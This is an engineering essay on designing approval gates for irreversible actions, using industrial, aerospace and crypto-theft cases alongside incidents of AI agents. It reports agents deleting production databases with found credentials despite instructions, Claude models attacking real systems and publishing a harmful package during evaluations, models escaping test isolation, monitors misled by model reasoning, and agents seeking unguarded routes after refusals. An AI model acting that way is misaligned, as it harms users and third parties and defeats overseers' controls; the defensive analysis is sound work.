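The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, killing some patients and seriously injuring others. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how AECL had changed the machine's interlocks.

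AECL and a French partner had built an earlier model, the Therac-20, around a machine that could run without a computer. Separate circuits monitored its electron beam, and mechanical interlocks prevented unsafe operation whatever the software did. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. One program set up the treatment, checked the set-up and turned on the beam. The new machine still had an interlock that could cut the power, but it responded only to hardware malfunctions, so it did not detect mistakes the program made while the hardware was working normally.

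Some of the mistakes happened because parts of the program ran at the same time and shared memory, so one part could change a value after another had checked it but before the machine acted on it. A gate has the same weakness if it leaves a gap between its check and the action.

*The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators linked to deaths in Tyler, Texas. Nobody had noticed the error, because the older machine's interlocks prevented any injuries. The Therac-20's good record was therefore weak evidence that its software was safe, and AECL reused some of that software in the Therac-25.

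In March 1983 AECL had analysed the new machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. AECL left out any remaining programming errors because it reasoned that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

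Confidence in the machine also delayed the response. In February 1986 AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. A month later it told the Tyler clinic the same. The clinic looked for an electrical fault, found none, and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the machine overdosed another patient.

In September 1985, a consultant to a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, recommended a separate sensor for the turntable, which moves the right equipment into the beam. AECL announced that change in February 1987, along with a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too strong. Leveson and Turner call this circuit an independent safety mechanism. It measures the radiation directly, so it can catch an overdose regardless of which software error caused it.

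Leveson's 30-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, reports that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. Similarly, when a company lets an agent write to live data because a model now reviews each command, the reviewing model may be good, but it replaces a limit that did not depend on any model.

### Guards that get in the way

People may disable the interlocks that protect them. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), reports a survey of 839 people, mostly workplace safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers had defeated the safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, permanently on 10 per cent and for particular tasks on the rest. In wood and metal processing, the estimated total was 39.6 per cent.

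These estimates come from people who chose to answer, many of whom the researchers found through trade fairs, journals and social media. In 2006, the accident insurers' federation HVBG published an earlier German survey of about 1,000 experts. It put the figure at 37 per cent or more of stationary machines, according to a summary on DGUV's website. The two figures may not be comparable, but both suggest that the practice is common.

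Workers defeat guards mainly to get a job done. When asked which tasks led to this most often, 63.3 per cent of respondents named finding and clearing faults, 52.1 per cent set-up and adjustment, and 51.1 per cent repair. Workers often need to watch the machine move during these tasks, which they can't do if it stops whenever the guard opens. They are less likely to defeat safeguards that interfere less with the work. About 45 per cent of respondents reported that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 15 per cent for devices such as light barriers.

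Half the respondents had seen a case in which a superior knew a safeguard had been bypassed. Where managers tolerated the practice, 36.8 per cent of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9 per cent elsewhere. Tolerance may not explain the whole difference, since a company with badly designed machines might have both more accidents and more tolerant managers.

The interlock on a movable guard is often a switch on the machine's frame that detects a matching part, called an actuator, on the guard. When the switch detects the actuator, the guard is normally closed. If somebody leaves a spare actuator in the switch, the condition is always satisfied and the machine runs with the guard open. In several cases, respondents said machines had arrived from the manufacturer with substitute actuators.

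A software gate can get stuck in the same way. An engineer clearing a backlog might set the usage check to "pass" for an afternoon and forget to change it back. The gate's records would then show that every deletion had met the condition. Overrides should therefore expire automatically, and if a condition has refused nothing for months, someone should investigate whether it has received only good requests or has stopped working.

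The German figures are also a reason to ask which legitimate work the gate obstructs. If engineers routinely need to delete temporary databases, a quick approved route for those deletions will protect the gate better than a rule against overrides.

### Two units running one program

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its launch sequence began, broke up and exploded. Two units measured its orientation and movement. One sent its data to the flight computer while the other ran alongside as a backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software.

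The program in each unit tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity in a 16-bit format, but the number exceeded the format's maximum of 32,767. Each unit detected the error and shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup shut down one 72-millisecond cycle before the active unit, so the flight computer had nothing to switch to when the active unit failed. The flight computer then treated that unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

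The calculation that failed had no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the earlier Ariane 4 could quickly resume a countdown halted late, a feature used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature and built up horizontal velocity much faster. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed physical limits or a wide margin would keep the values in range. Nobody tested the units with Ariane 5's flight path.

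The board traced the shutdown rule to a design culture that considered only random hardware failures. Switching off a faulty unit makes sense when a component fails by chance, because the other unit probably still works. But both units contained the same design error, and the flight triggered it in both. In the beta-factor model, β for this fault was 1, and a third identical unit would have failed too. The board recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct.

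Blocking the action when something goes wrong is safe only if the system can stop without causing harm. That is true of a database deletion, which can wait another week, but not of the guidance of a rocket in flight. The misread diagnostic output is closer to how a gate could fail. If the server's log returns an error code and the gate treats it as a count of zero reads, the gate will count a broken log as evidence that nobody uses the database.

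### Three signatures and one screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept part of its holdings in a wallet that required signatures from at least three people to release funds. On 21 February 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion from that wallet. Major news reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever, according to Communications of the ACM. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, according to the NUS FinTech Lab.

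In the Bybit hack, the wallet checked that enough authorised keys had signed the transaction. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) counts three valid signatures from six possible signers. The signers had checked the transaction on a web page run by Safe{Wallet}, which supplied the wallet software. CertiK reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said they all saw the correct destination and a genuine web address. But attackers had altered the page's code to send a different transaction to the signers' keys. NCC Group explains that this transaction gave the attackers control of the wallet.

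Each signature was tied to one exact transaction, as a gate's approvals should be. This would have prevented anyone from substituting another transaction after signing, but it could not help here because the substitution happened before signing.

The three signatures protected Bybit against a dishonest employee or a stolen key, but not against a failure in the web page that all three signers relied on. A fourth or fifth signer looking at the same page would probably have signed as well.

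Ordinary use would not have exposed the change. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that the investigation Bybit commissioned dated the altered code to 19 February, two days before the theft. The code acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other, unidentified address, so the page would have worked normally for everyone else. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that the attackers avoided notice by working during the normal hours of the developer whose access they used.

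A separate program could have read the transaction from the signing device and listed its effects, giving at least one signer a different source of information. A fixed rule that required extra conditions, or a day's delay, for any transaction that changed who controlled the wallet might also have worked, since routine transfers never need to do that. Curvegrid reports that the thieves emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, or less than three minutes at the usual 12 seconds per block.

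### A route without a gate

Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions did not apply at PocketOS because it did not cover the API that the agent used. Another customer had already lost a database because of the same gap. In *Postgres volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a user asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April 2026. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. PocketOS lost its data on 24 April, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026).

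The company had therefore documented the gap in the service before the accident, but nobody had treated it as a missing safeguard.

Railway has since closed that route, but another remains. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer describes erasing a live database with a command inside the database itself. The customer asked for the same recovery that PocketOS had received and was told the two cases were "very different scenarios". Railway's protection delays deletion of the storage volume, but a command inside the database leaves the volume in place, so the delay never takes effect. A gate on volume deletion therefore needs a second check in the database server.

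*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives PocketOS founder Crane's side of the incident. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a password problem. It looked for a token and found this one in an unrelated file. Its instructions included a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

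Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both may be right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict which projects or environments a token works in, not what it can do there. Either kind of limit would have added a missing condition. For example, with a token that could only manage domains, the agent could not have deleted anything.

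Other agents have destroyed data through similar gaps. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and the backups restored only part of the data. The agent at PocketOS also wrote afterward that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Both cases lacked an independent check of which environment the command would affect. Separate credentials provide that check, because an agent whose password works only on the test database gets an error message if it tries to wipe the live one by mistake.

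In the disputed Swedish television case, the missing condition was a working backup, whoever deleted the season.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. The count shows that such cases are not unique, but a collection of known incidents cannot show how often they occur, and Cyera sells data-security products.

### Isolation that nobody tested

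Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each test gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve hidden information from another machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environments. Neither company noticed the problem until Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for signs of internet access. Anthropic began that search only because OpenAI had just disclosed an incident of its own.

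The models were running without some of their usual safeguards because the tests were meant to measure what they could do. That was acceptable only if the test environment was isolated, but nobody had built anything to detect whether it was. The evidence for isolation was a configuration that both companies believed to be correct and a sentence in the model's instructions, which would have been the same whether the network was open or closed.

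In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional one, found the real one online and attacked it in four runs, gaining access to several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and then PyPI's own security system removed it. PyPI's check worked because it did not depend on what Anthropic, Irregular or the model believed about the test.

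Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had referred to the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic withdrew part of that judgement. It concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when researchers showed them the same computer output without the preceding conversation.

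These incidents show that a company cannot always rely on an agent to stop when it sees that it is about to do real damage. One research model did stop once it concluded that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran that part of the test, the model usually continued. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures apply to real systems.

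One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning stated firmly that the environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The monitor was a separate program, but it relied on the agent's own account of whether the environment was real.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It believes that working isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. In its own high-risk tests, a classifier blocks attempts to leave the environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

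An interlock can easily check isolation directly. Before a test starts, a program on the test machine tries to reach several outside addresses, and the test proceeds only if every attempt fails. The Parallax system checks its reasoning process in a similar way at each start. Since somebody may change the network later, the program should keep trying during the test and stop the test if an attempt succeeds.

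### Accidents do not look for gaps

The fuze analogy is weakest here because an AI may try a second way past an interlock when the first fails. Fuze engineers can estimate how often drops, fires and stray currents occur, and choose arming conditions that none of them is likely to satisfy. Their one-in-a-million figure is for accidents like these, which happen regardless of where the fuze is weak.

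Let p(x) be the probability that a bad request takes the form x, and m(x) the chance that the gate lets that form through. The gate's ordinary miss rate is the average

Σ p(x) × m(x).

Somebody who knows the gate and wants to get past it will pick the form with the highest m(x), so the miss rate against that person is

max m(x).

A gate can have a tiny average miss rate and still fail every time against one method. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely ways to attempt a deletion, and the gate always blocks all but one, which it never blocks. Its average miss rate is 1 in 10,000, but an attacker who knows about the gap gets through on every attempt. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen attempts would fail to reveal the gap about 90 per cent of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰).

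The altered Bybit page is an extreme case of this difference. It misled every signer who used it at the one customer the attackers targeted, but almost nobody when averaged over all customers.

Miss rates also can't be multiplied to estimate the risk from a deliberate attack. Two conditions may be independent with respect to accidents because no fault affects both, but an attacker can satisfy the first and then spend days working on the second. The chance of success then depends on what the attacker can control, and the rates at which the conditions fail by chance are little help in estimating it.

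An agent's behavior can fall between an accident and an attack, because it may search for a way to finish its task without aiming to cause harm. Anthropic warns its partners that agents will often look for other ways to complete a task when it is impossible or its target is offline. In one of the incidents, a model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 others. The models in these incidents needed no special skill to reach the internet, because the path was open. In July 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment that was meant to be isolated.

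This means false refusals can lead to unguarded actions as well as lost time. If a gate wrongly blocks a deletion and leaves the agent running with the task unfinished, the agent has a reason to look for another route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gate wrongly refuses 50 good requests a month and the agent finds an unguarded route after 1 in 100 of those refusals. The company would then have an unguarded deletion about once every two months, even if every request was good. Most of those deletions would be harmless because the requests were good, but the next bad request could take the same route.

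For a high-consequence action, a refusal should therefore end the attempt and pass the matter to a person, as Anthropic's classifier does. An agent can still look for alternatives if the action is easy to reverse, such as editing a file.

### Conditions beyond the agent's reach

If no sequence of an agent's actions can satisfy a condition, the agent cannot get past it by trying harder or by knowing exactly how it works. For example, an agent that has read all the documentation for a hardware key still needs a person to touch the key.

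The condition must also cover every route. In the example with 10,000 ways to attempt a deletion, suppose the database server deletes nothing until the finance team confirms by telephone, and the team wrongly approves 1 bad request in 10. The call is far less accurate than the original gate, which misses 1 in 10,000, but it also covers the overlooked route, so it cuts an attacker's chance of success per attempt from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. If the company required the call only on the routes it knew about, the chance would stay at 100 per cent.

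Similarly, PocketOS got its data back because the agent could not reach Railway's offsite copies. Crane had first restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping rental firms reconstruct recent bookings from payment records and emails.

However, people are often wrong about what is out of reach. Anthropic and Irregular thought the internet was. Bybit's signers had no reason to think that an attacker could alter a page on a genuine site, and Crane did not know that a token for managing domains could delete a database. An agent's reach also changes whenever someone gives it a new tool or leaves a password in a file, and more capable models will find routes that earlier ones missed. An agent that can write to the person who approves its actions can also try to influence that person.

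These mistakes would have been easier to find than an unknown flaw in a reviewing model's judgement. A short connection test would have shown that the internet was open, and a list of the token's permissions would have shown that it could delete volumes. Bybit's case is harder, because the signers would have needed to compare the page with a second source that the attackers had not altered. Each check covers only the system as it is that day, so a company has to repeat it whenever the agent, its tools or its accounts change.

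## How many conditions are enough, and how can a gate be shown to work?

A gate with three independent conditions, each wrongly refusing 2 per cent of good requests, blocks about 5.9 per cent of them. These refusals delay people whose requests should have gone through at once, and some of those people will look for a way around the gate. Each condition therefore has to prevent enough harm to justify the good requests it blocks.

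Process plants face the same trade-off. Their sensors shut the plant down when they detect danger, but a shutdown when there is no danger, known as a spurious trip, stops production. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) rates each arrangement of sensors on both failures to shut down and spurious trips. In one common arrangement, either of two devices can stop the plant, just as either condition can block the action in a gate that requires two.

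IEC 61511, the standard for these plant systems, requires designers to specify a spurious trip rate. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, writes that engineers are often preoccupied with the safety target and unfamiliar with the spurious trip rate. A company that specifies a gate should likewise write down how many good requests it is prepared to block.

### All three, or any two of three

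The table compares four rules using invented figures. Each condition misses 1 per cent of bad requests and refuses 2 per cent of good ones. In the last two columns, a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each condition's misses and a tenth of its wrong refusals, as in the beta-factor model.

| Conditions that must hold | Bad requests permitted per million (independent) | Good requests refused (independent) | Bad requests permitted per million (shared cause) | Good requests refused (shared cause) |
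|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 10,000 | 2.0% | 10,000 | 2.0% |
| Both of two | 100 | 4.0% | 1,080 | 3.8% |
| All three | 1 | 5.9% | 1,000 | 5.5% |
| Any two of three | 298 | 0.12% | 1,240 | 0.30% |

With independent errors, requiring all three conditions lets through about 300 times fewer bad requests than requiring any two, but blocks about 50 times as many good ones. That is worthwhile for an action that could end a business. With the shared cause, requiring all three lets through only a fifth fewer bad requests and still blocks 18 times as many good ones, so a company gains very little protection by requiring unanimity among conditions with a common weakness.

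The shared cause slightly reduces false refusals when every condition must hold, because some mistaken refusals now fall on the same requests. The functional safety consultancy exida describes the same effect in plants where either of two devices can trigger a shutdown.

A gate that requires any two of three conditions permits about three times as many bad requests as a gate that requires both of two, because there are three pairs of conditions that could fail together. Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* gives the same factor of three for plant switches.

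Voting suits repeated measurements of the same fact. If three separate recorders count reads of a database and each is out of service 2 per cent of the time, accepting any two that agree avoids most of the needless refusals that requiring all three would cause. Conditions that check different facts are not suited to a vote, because a good backup can't make up for an owner who wants to keep the data. A gate can therefore use a vote within a condition and still require every condition to hold.

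*What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors* (2021) reports that many plants installed three sensors with two-of-three voting to reduce spurious trips, and many used the middle reading of three sensors to steady their control systems. Both were good ideas, but some plants then used the same three sensors for control and protection without properly analysing the result. A fault in the sensors could then both cause a dangerous state and hide it. An agent and its gate have the same problem if both read one usage log. When the log stops recording, the agent concludes that nobody uses the database, and the gate's check passes because it relies on the same log.

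### When another condition pays for itself

The value of another condition depends on what the gate still lets through. Suppose a company handles 1,000 deletion requests a year, of which 10 are bad. A wrong deletion costs $1 million, and a false refusal costs $200 in staff time. With one condition from the table, the expected loss from wrong deletions is $100,000 a year. A second, independent condition reduces that to $1,000 but adds about $3,900 in false refusals. A third saves another $990 but adds about $3,800 in false refusals.

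If a wrong deletion would cost $100 million, the third condition saves $99,000 on average and is clearly worth adding. The case for more protection is stronger than this average implies when a single loss would close the company.

The shared cause affects which condition the company should add next. With two conditions that share it, the expected loss is about $10,800. Adding a third that also shares it saves only $800, while a much cruder check that misses 1 bad request in 10 but is unaffected by the shared cause saves about $9,700. The company should therefore look for the cause that all its existing conditions share, and any further refusals it accepts should come from a condition unaffected by that cause.

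### Can extra safeguards make things worse?

These calculations assume that adding a safeguard doesn't change the others. The political scientist Scott Sagan disputed this assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure.

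An added part can disable the parts it was meant to back up. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints an example from Sagan in which 40 per cent of an aircraft engine's failures, such as fires, also destroy the other engines. If each engine fails on one flight in 1,000, an aircraft with one engine is lost on 1,000 flights per million. With two engines the figure falls to about 800, but with three it rises to about 1,200, because each engine is another possible source of fire. According to Sagan, Boeing used this type of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because each new recruit could be an accomplice of the attackers.

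*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes an example of this danger in aviation. In July 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded. The other two engines still provided ample thrust, but fragments severed all three hydraulic systems, and the crew could no longer steer normally.

This argument applies only in part to a gate that requires every condition. A broken condition can block a good action, or pass a bad one that other conditions may still stop, but its failure alone can't cause an action such as deleting a database. The harm comes from the access a condition needs to work. For example, a service that test-restores backups needs an account that can read them, and an intruder could steal that account. Each new condition should therefore get only the access it needs, and never the power to carry out the action.

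Sagan's next concern is that people make less effort when they expect others to do the work. Engines can't do this, because they have no awareness of each other. Brewer (2009), in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, teaches nuclear weapon engineers to expect this problem in people. A person who checks a colleague's work is much more likely to make an error than the colleague was, because checkers usually don't expect to find much wrong.

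People may also take more risks once they feel protected. Sagan's main case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the two rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in a booster rocket. The second ring was meant to seal the joint if the first leaked. The night before the launch, four managers at the booster's manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold affected both rings. Other accounts attribute the decision to pressure to launch, or to an organisation that had grown used to accepting risk, so it is unclear how much the spare ring mattered. A company would repeat the pattern if adding a third condition to its gate led it to stop paying for backups.

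Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, replied that Sagan had given a warning, not a reason to hire fewer guards. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), he reworked Sagan's illustration, in which a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, the force's effectiveness peaks at 84 per cent with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and no longer collapses as more are added. With a multiplier of 0.95, it soon approaches 100 per cent and stays there.

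No public data showed which of these curves was right. Bunn proposed learning the true shape from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. More guards also allow a site to require two people for a critical task, which a small force may not be able to do.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms: shared failures, slackening and extra risk-taking. Shared failures could make adding guards counterproductive. Slackening led to wasted effort and made shared failures worse, but extra risk-taking alone did not make adding guards counterproductive. Because the model was built from Sagan's hypotheses, it can test whether they fit together but not how strong the effects are at a real site.

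### Complexity and its critics

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) summarises a broader argument that the sociologist Charles Perrow made after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that some systems have so many interacting parts, and so little slack between them, that small faults combine in ways nobody can foresee or stop in time. He called accidents in such systems "normal" and argued that backups make matters worse by adding more parts. For example, a safety device in the Fermi reactor broke off and blocked the coolant flow it was meant to protect.

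Other researchers answered that some organisations run dangerous, complicated operations for years with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where they found technical skill, close attention to small problems and a habit of learning from them. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that these organisations depended on staff who stayed alert to what they might be missing, as well as on redundancy.

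Leveson and colleagues think both sides classified systems too loosely. Perrow's scheme ranks nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone technologies despite their good safety records, and ranks refineries low despite their many accidents. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers built in slack by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart. Leveson and colleagues accept Perrow's criticism of redundancy but reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable, because designers can often remove the hazard instead. They rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to make something safe.

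A gate can't avoid all complexity, because some part has to combine the results of its conditions. Downer explains that this part must be at least as dependable as what it manages, but duplicating it would require another part to choose between the copies, and so on without end. The part of the gate that issues grants is a single point of failure of this kind, which is another reason to keep it small.

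### Which actions need a gate

Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much an AI system may do alone:

- consequence, or how severe the harm is if the action is wrong
- reversibility, or whether and how quickly someone can undo it
- time-criticality, which compares the time available with the time a competent person needs to review the action
- verifiability, or whether a check exists that is independent of the system taking the action
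- adversarial exposure, or whether an outsider can shape the information behind the action, or the action touches the checks themselves

Reversibility matters most, because it "converts an error into a cost". The criteria set the highest level of autonomy for each kind of action.

| Highest level | What happens | When Ghanem allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | The system acts, and people learn of it afterwards or not at all | Undo is fast and automatic, harm is low, an independent check exists and outsiders have little influence |
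| Bounded autonomy | The system acts within limits that a person set in advance, and a person can stop it | There is no time for review, and the action is reversible or independently checkable; or only one requirement for full autonomy is missing |
| Approved autonomy | A person approves each action | Harm is severe or undo is poor, and there is time for an informed review |
| Advice only | The system proposes, and a person decides and acts | No good independent check exists, and harm is severe or outsiders have influence |

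People always make decisions such as whether to change the policy, widen the limits, replace a model or switch off a control. Otherwise, an agent could edit the deletion rules and then delete without approval.

The criteria lead to different results for actions that use the same tool. Deleting a temporary test database that a script can rebuild in a minute qualifies for full autonomy. Mistakenly deleting the old orders database would cause severe harm, but the deletion isn't urgent, so a person can approve it first.

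Ghanem leaves the thresholds for "high" and "low" to each organisation, which makes the scheme easy to adopt but hard to compare between companies. The text limits bounded autonomy to reversible actions, but the rule in the table would let a system take an irreversible action alone if time were short and an independent check existed. For a high-consequence action, the text's stricter limit is safer to follow.

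Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends a simpler scheme to developers. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run without review, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. A gateway applies the tiers before the agent can act, and an automated filter removes requests that break policy before they reach a reviewer. AWS warns that treating every action alike either severely slows routine work or lets a dangerous decision through.

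Three details of that advice need care in a gate for high-consequence actions. AWS suggests showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning, but Ghanem wants the reviewer to form a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. AWS also recommends a time limit after which an unanswered request passes to another reviewer or falls back to a safe default, which for a deletion can only be refusal. The top tier requires one approval, so actions such as the database deletion need a further tier in which several independent conditions must hold.

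### Making the action reversible instead

Snapshots, delays and limits are alternatives to gates. A gate has to allow or block an action before anyone sees its effects. An undo mechanism doesn't require that decision and never wrongly blocks an action, so agents and staff have no reason to avoid it.

Suppose the company's 10 bad requests a year concern databases that staff could rebuild for $2,000 each. Without protection, they would cost $20,000 a year. The gate with two independent conditions stops nearly all of them, but its 39 false refusals cost about $7,800. A snapshot that lets staff reverse 99 in 100 wrong deletions, at $50 each, reduces the total to about $700 plus storage, so it is a better choice than the gate here.

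For the databases worth $1 million, the same snapshot leaves an expected loss of about $100,000 a year from the 1 in 100 it can't restore, so the company also needs the gate. The snapshot and the gate work better together than two similar gates would, because the decision to undo a deletion can use evidence that didn't exist when the deletion was approved. For example, if a billing program crashes the morning after a deletion, the crash reveals a dependency that every earlier check may have missed.

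Relying on an undo is better than adding a gate when people will notice the mistake before the undo expires, recovery is quick enough, nobody outside the organization has acted on the result, and the agent can't destroy the backup. The tax archive doesn't meet the first condition if the company keeps snapshots for only 30 days, which is the default in Parallax, because nobody opens the archive for most of the year. A backup kept for 13 months would meet it. But if the company is deleting the records because it has no right to keep personal data, keeping a backup that long would defeat the purpose of the deletion.

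A delay can also be a rehearsal. Before deleting the old database, the company can block all access to it for a month and see what breaks, which some administrators call a scream test. The company can undo the block in seconds, and the test exposes programs that nobody had recorded, though it still misses those that run less than once a month.

Limits can cap the damage from actions that can't be undone. If an agent may send at most $500 per payment and $2,000 a day, a fault that goes unnoticed for three days costs at most $6,000. That cap holds even if an attacker writes requests that pass every other check, provided the agent can't raise the limit or use another account. Limits don't help when an action can't be done in smaller amounts, such as opening a valve or publishing a secret.

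### Decisions too fast to review

Some actions can't wait for a person to approve them. When someone tries thousands of stolen passwords on a website, or a machine starts sending customer records to an unknown address, an hour's delay may be worse than a mistaken response. Requiring a person to approve each response would soon create a bottleneck, and the company would remove the requirement.

Ghanem has an accountable person set an "action envelope" in advance, which defines what the system may do at speed and within what bounds. Actions inside the envelope run immediately, and people audit them afterwards. Actions outside it need approval first, and the system can't take any that are too urgent to wait. For example, blocking a suspicious address for a fixed period fits inside the envelope, but disconnecting a live server fits only if the company has tested an automatic way to restore it.

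The envelope needs limits on the total as well as on each action. An agent might have permission to disconnect any server for 30 minutes, which is harmless if it disconnects one but causes a complete outage if it disconnects 200 at once. A sensible envelope would let it disconnect perhaps three at once and exclude the payment system.

Auditing afterwards is likely to find repeated mistakes but usually misses single ones. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and auditors examine a random 5 per cent, they have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding an error that affects 1 action in 100 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), but only a 5 per cent chance of finding a single disaster. Pre-authorised limits therefore suit reversible actions and can't replace a gate for irreversible ones.

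### How many tests would prove it?

Suppose a gate blocks every one of n bad requests in a test. If its true miss rate is p, and the requests are independent, the chance of that clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for small p.

Showing that a gate misses fewer than 1 bad request in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a miss, and showing that it misses fewer than 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one test is a miss, the first figure rises to about 4,700. EBL-Core's test program gave the right decision on 34 fixed inputs. Even if those inputs had been a random sample of real requests, that result would rule out only error rates above about 8 per cent.

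Testing people is harder still. If an approver catches all of 30 planted requests, the company can conclude only that the approver misses fewer than about 1 in 10, and at one planted request a month, that test takes two and a half years. A longer test would also tire the approver, so the results would partly reflect fatigue. A company should therefore make only a modest assumption about how reliably people catch bad requests, and not rely on a miss rate too low for it ever to measure.

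Engineers have long used redundancy to get around this limit. Downer notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires each safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Testing one unit to that standard would take more than 300,000 years. As with a fuze's two safety features, engineers instead test the redundant parts separately and multiply their failure rates, so they must show that the parts fail independently. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying into volcanic ash. The industry had considered the loss of all four so unlikely that pilots learned to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft had descended below the ash cloud.

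### What fuze engineers do instead

Since no one can test a fuze three million times, the people who approve fuzes combine analysis, deliberately unfair tests and outside review. Fowler wants the analysis done before the designers commit to hardware.

The main tool is the fault tree, which the draft of MIL-STD-1316F required. Engineers put the accident at the top and mark where one fault is enough to cause it and where several must coincide. For the database gate, the top of the tree is "the company loses records it needs". Three branches lead to it: the deletion bypasses the gate, another command replaces the approved one, or every condition is met even though the deletion is wrong.

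Although the gate has five conditions, two errors are enough to cause the accident in the last branch. If the owner lists the tax archive by mistake, only the finance team can still stop the deletion. Engineers search the tree for the smallest sets of faults that can cause the accident at the top, because the size of the smallest set is a better measure of a gate's strength than the number of its conditions. The tree helps only if it includes the faults that matter, and the makers of the Therac-25 left programming errors out of theirs.

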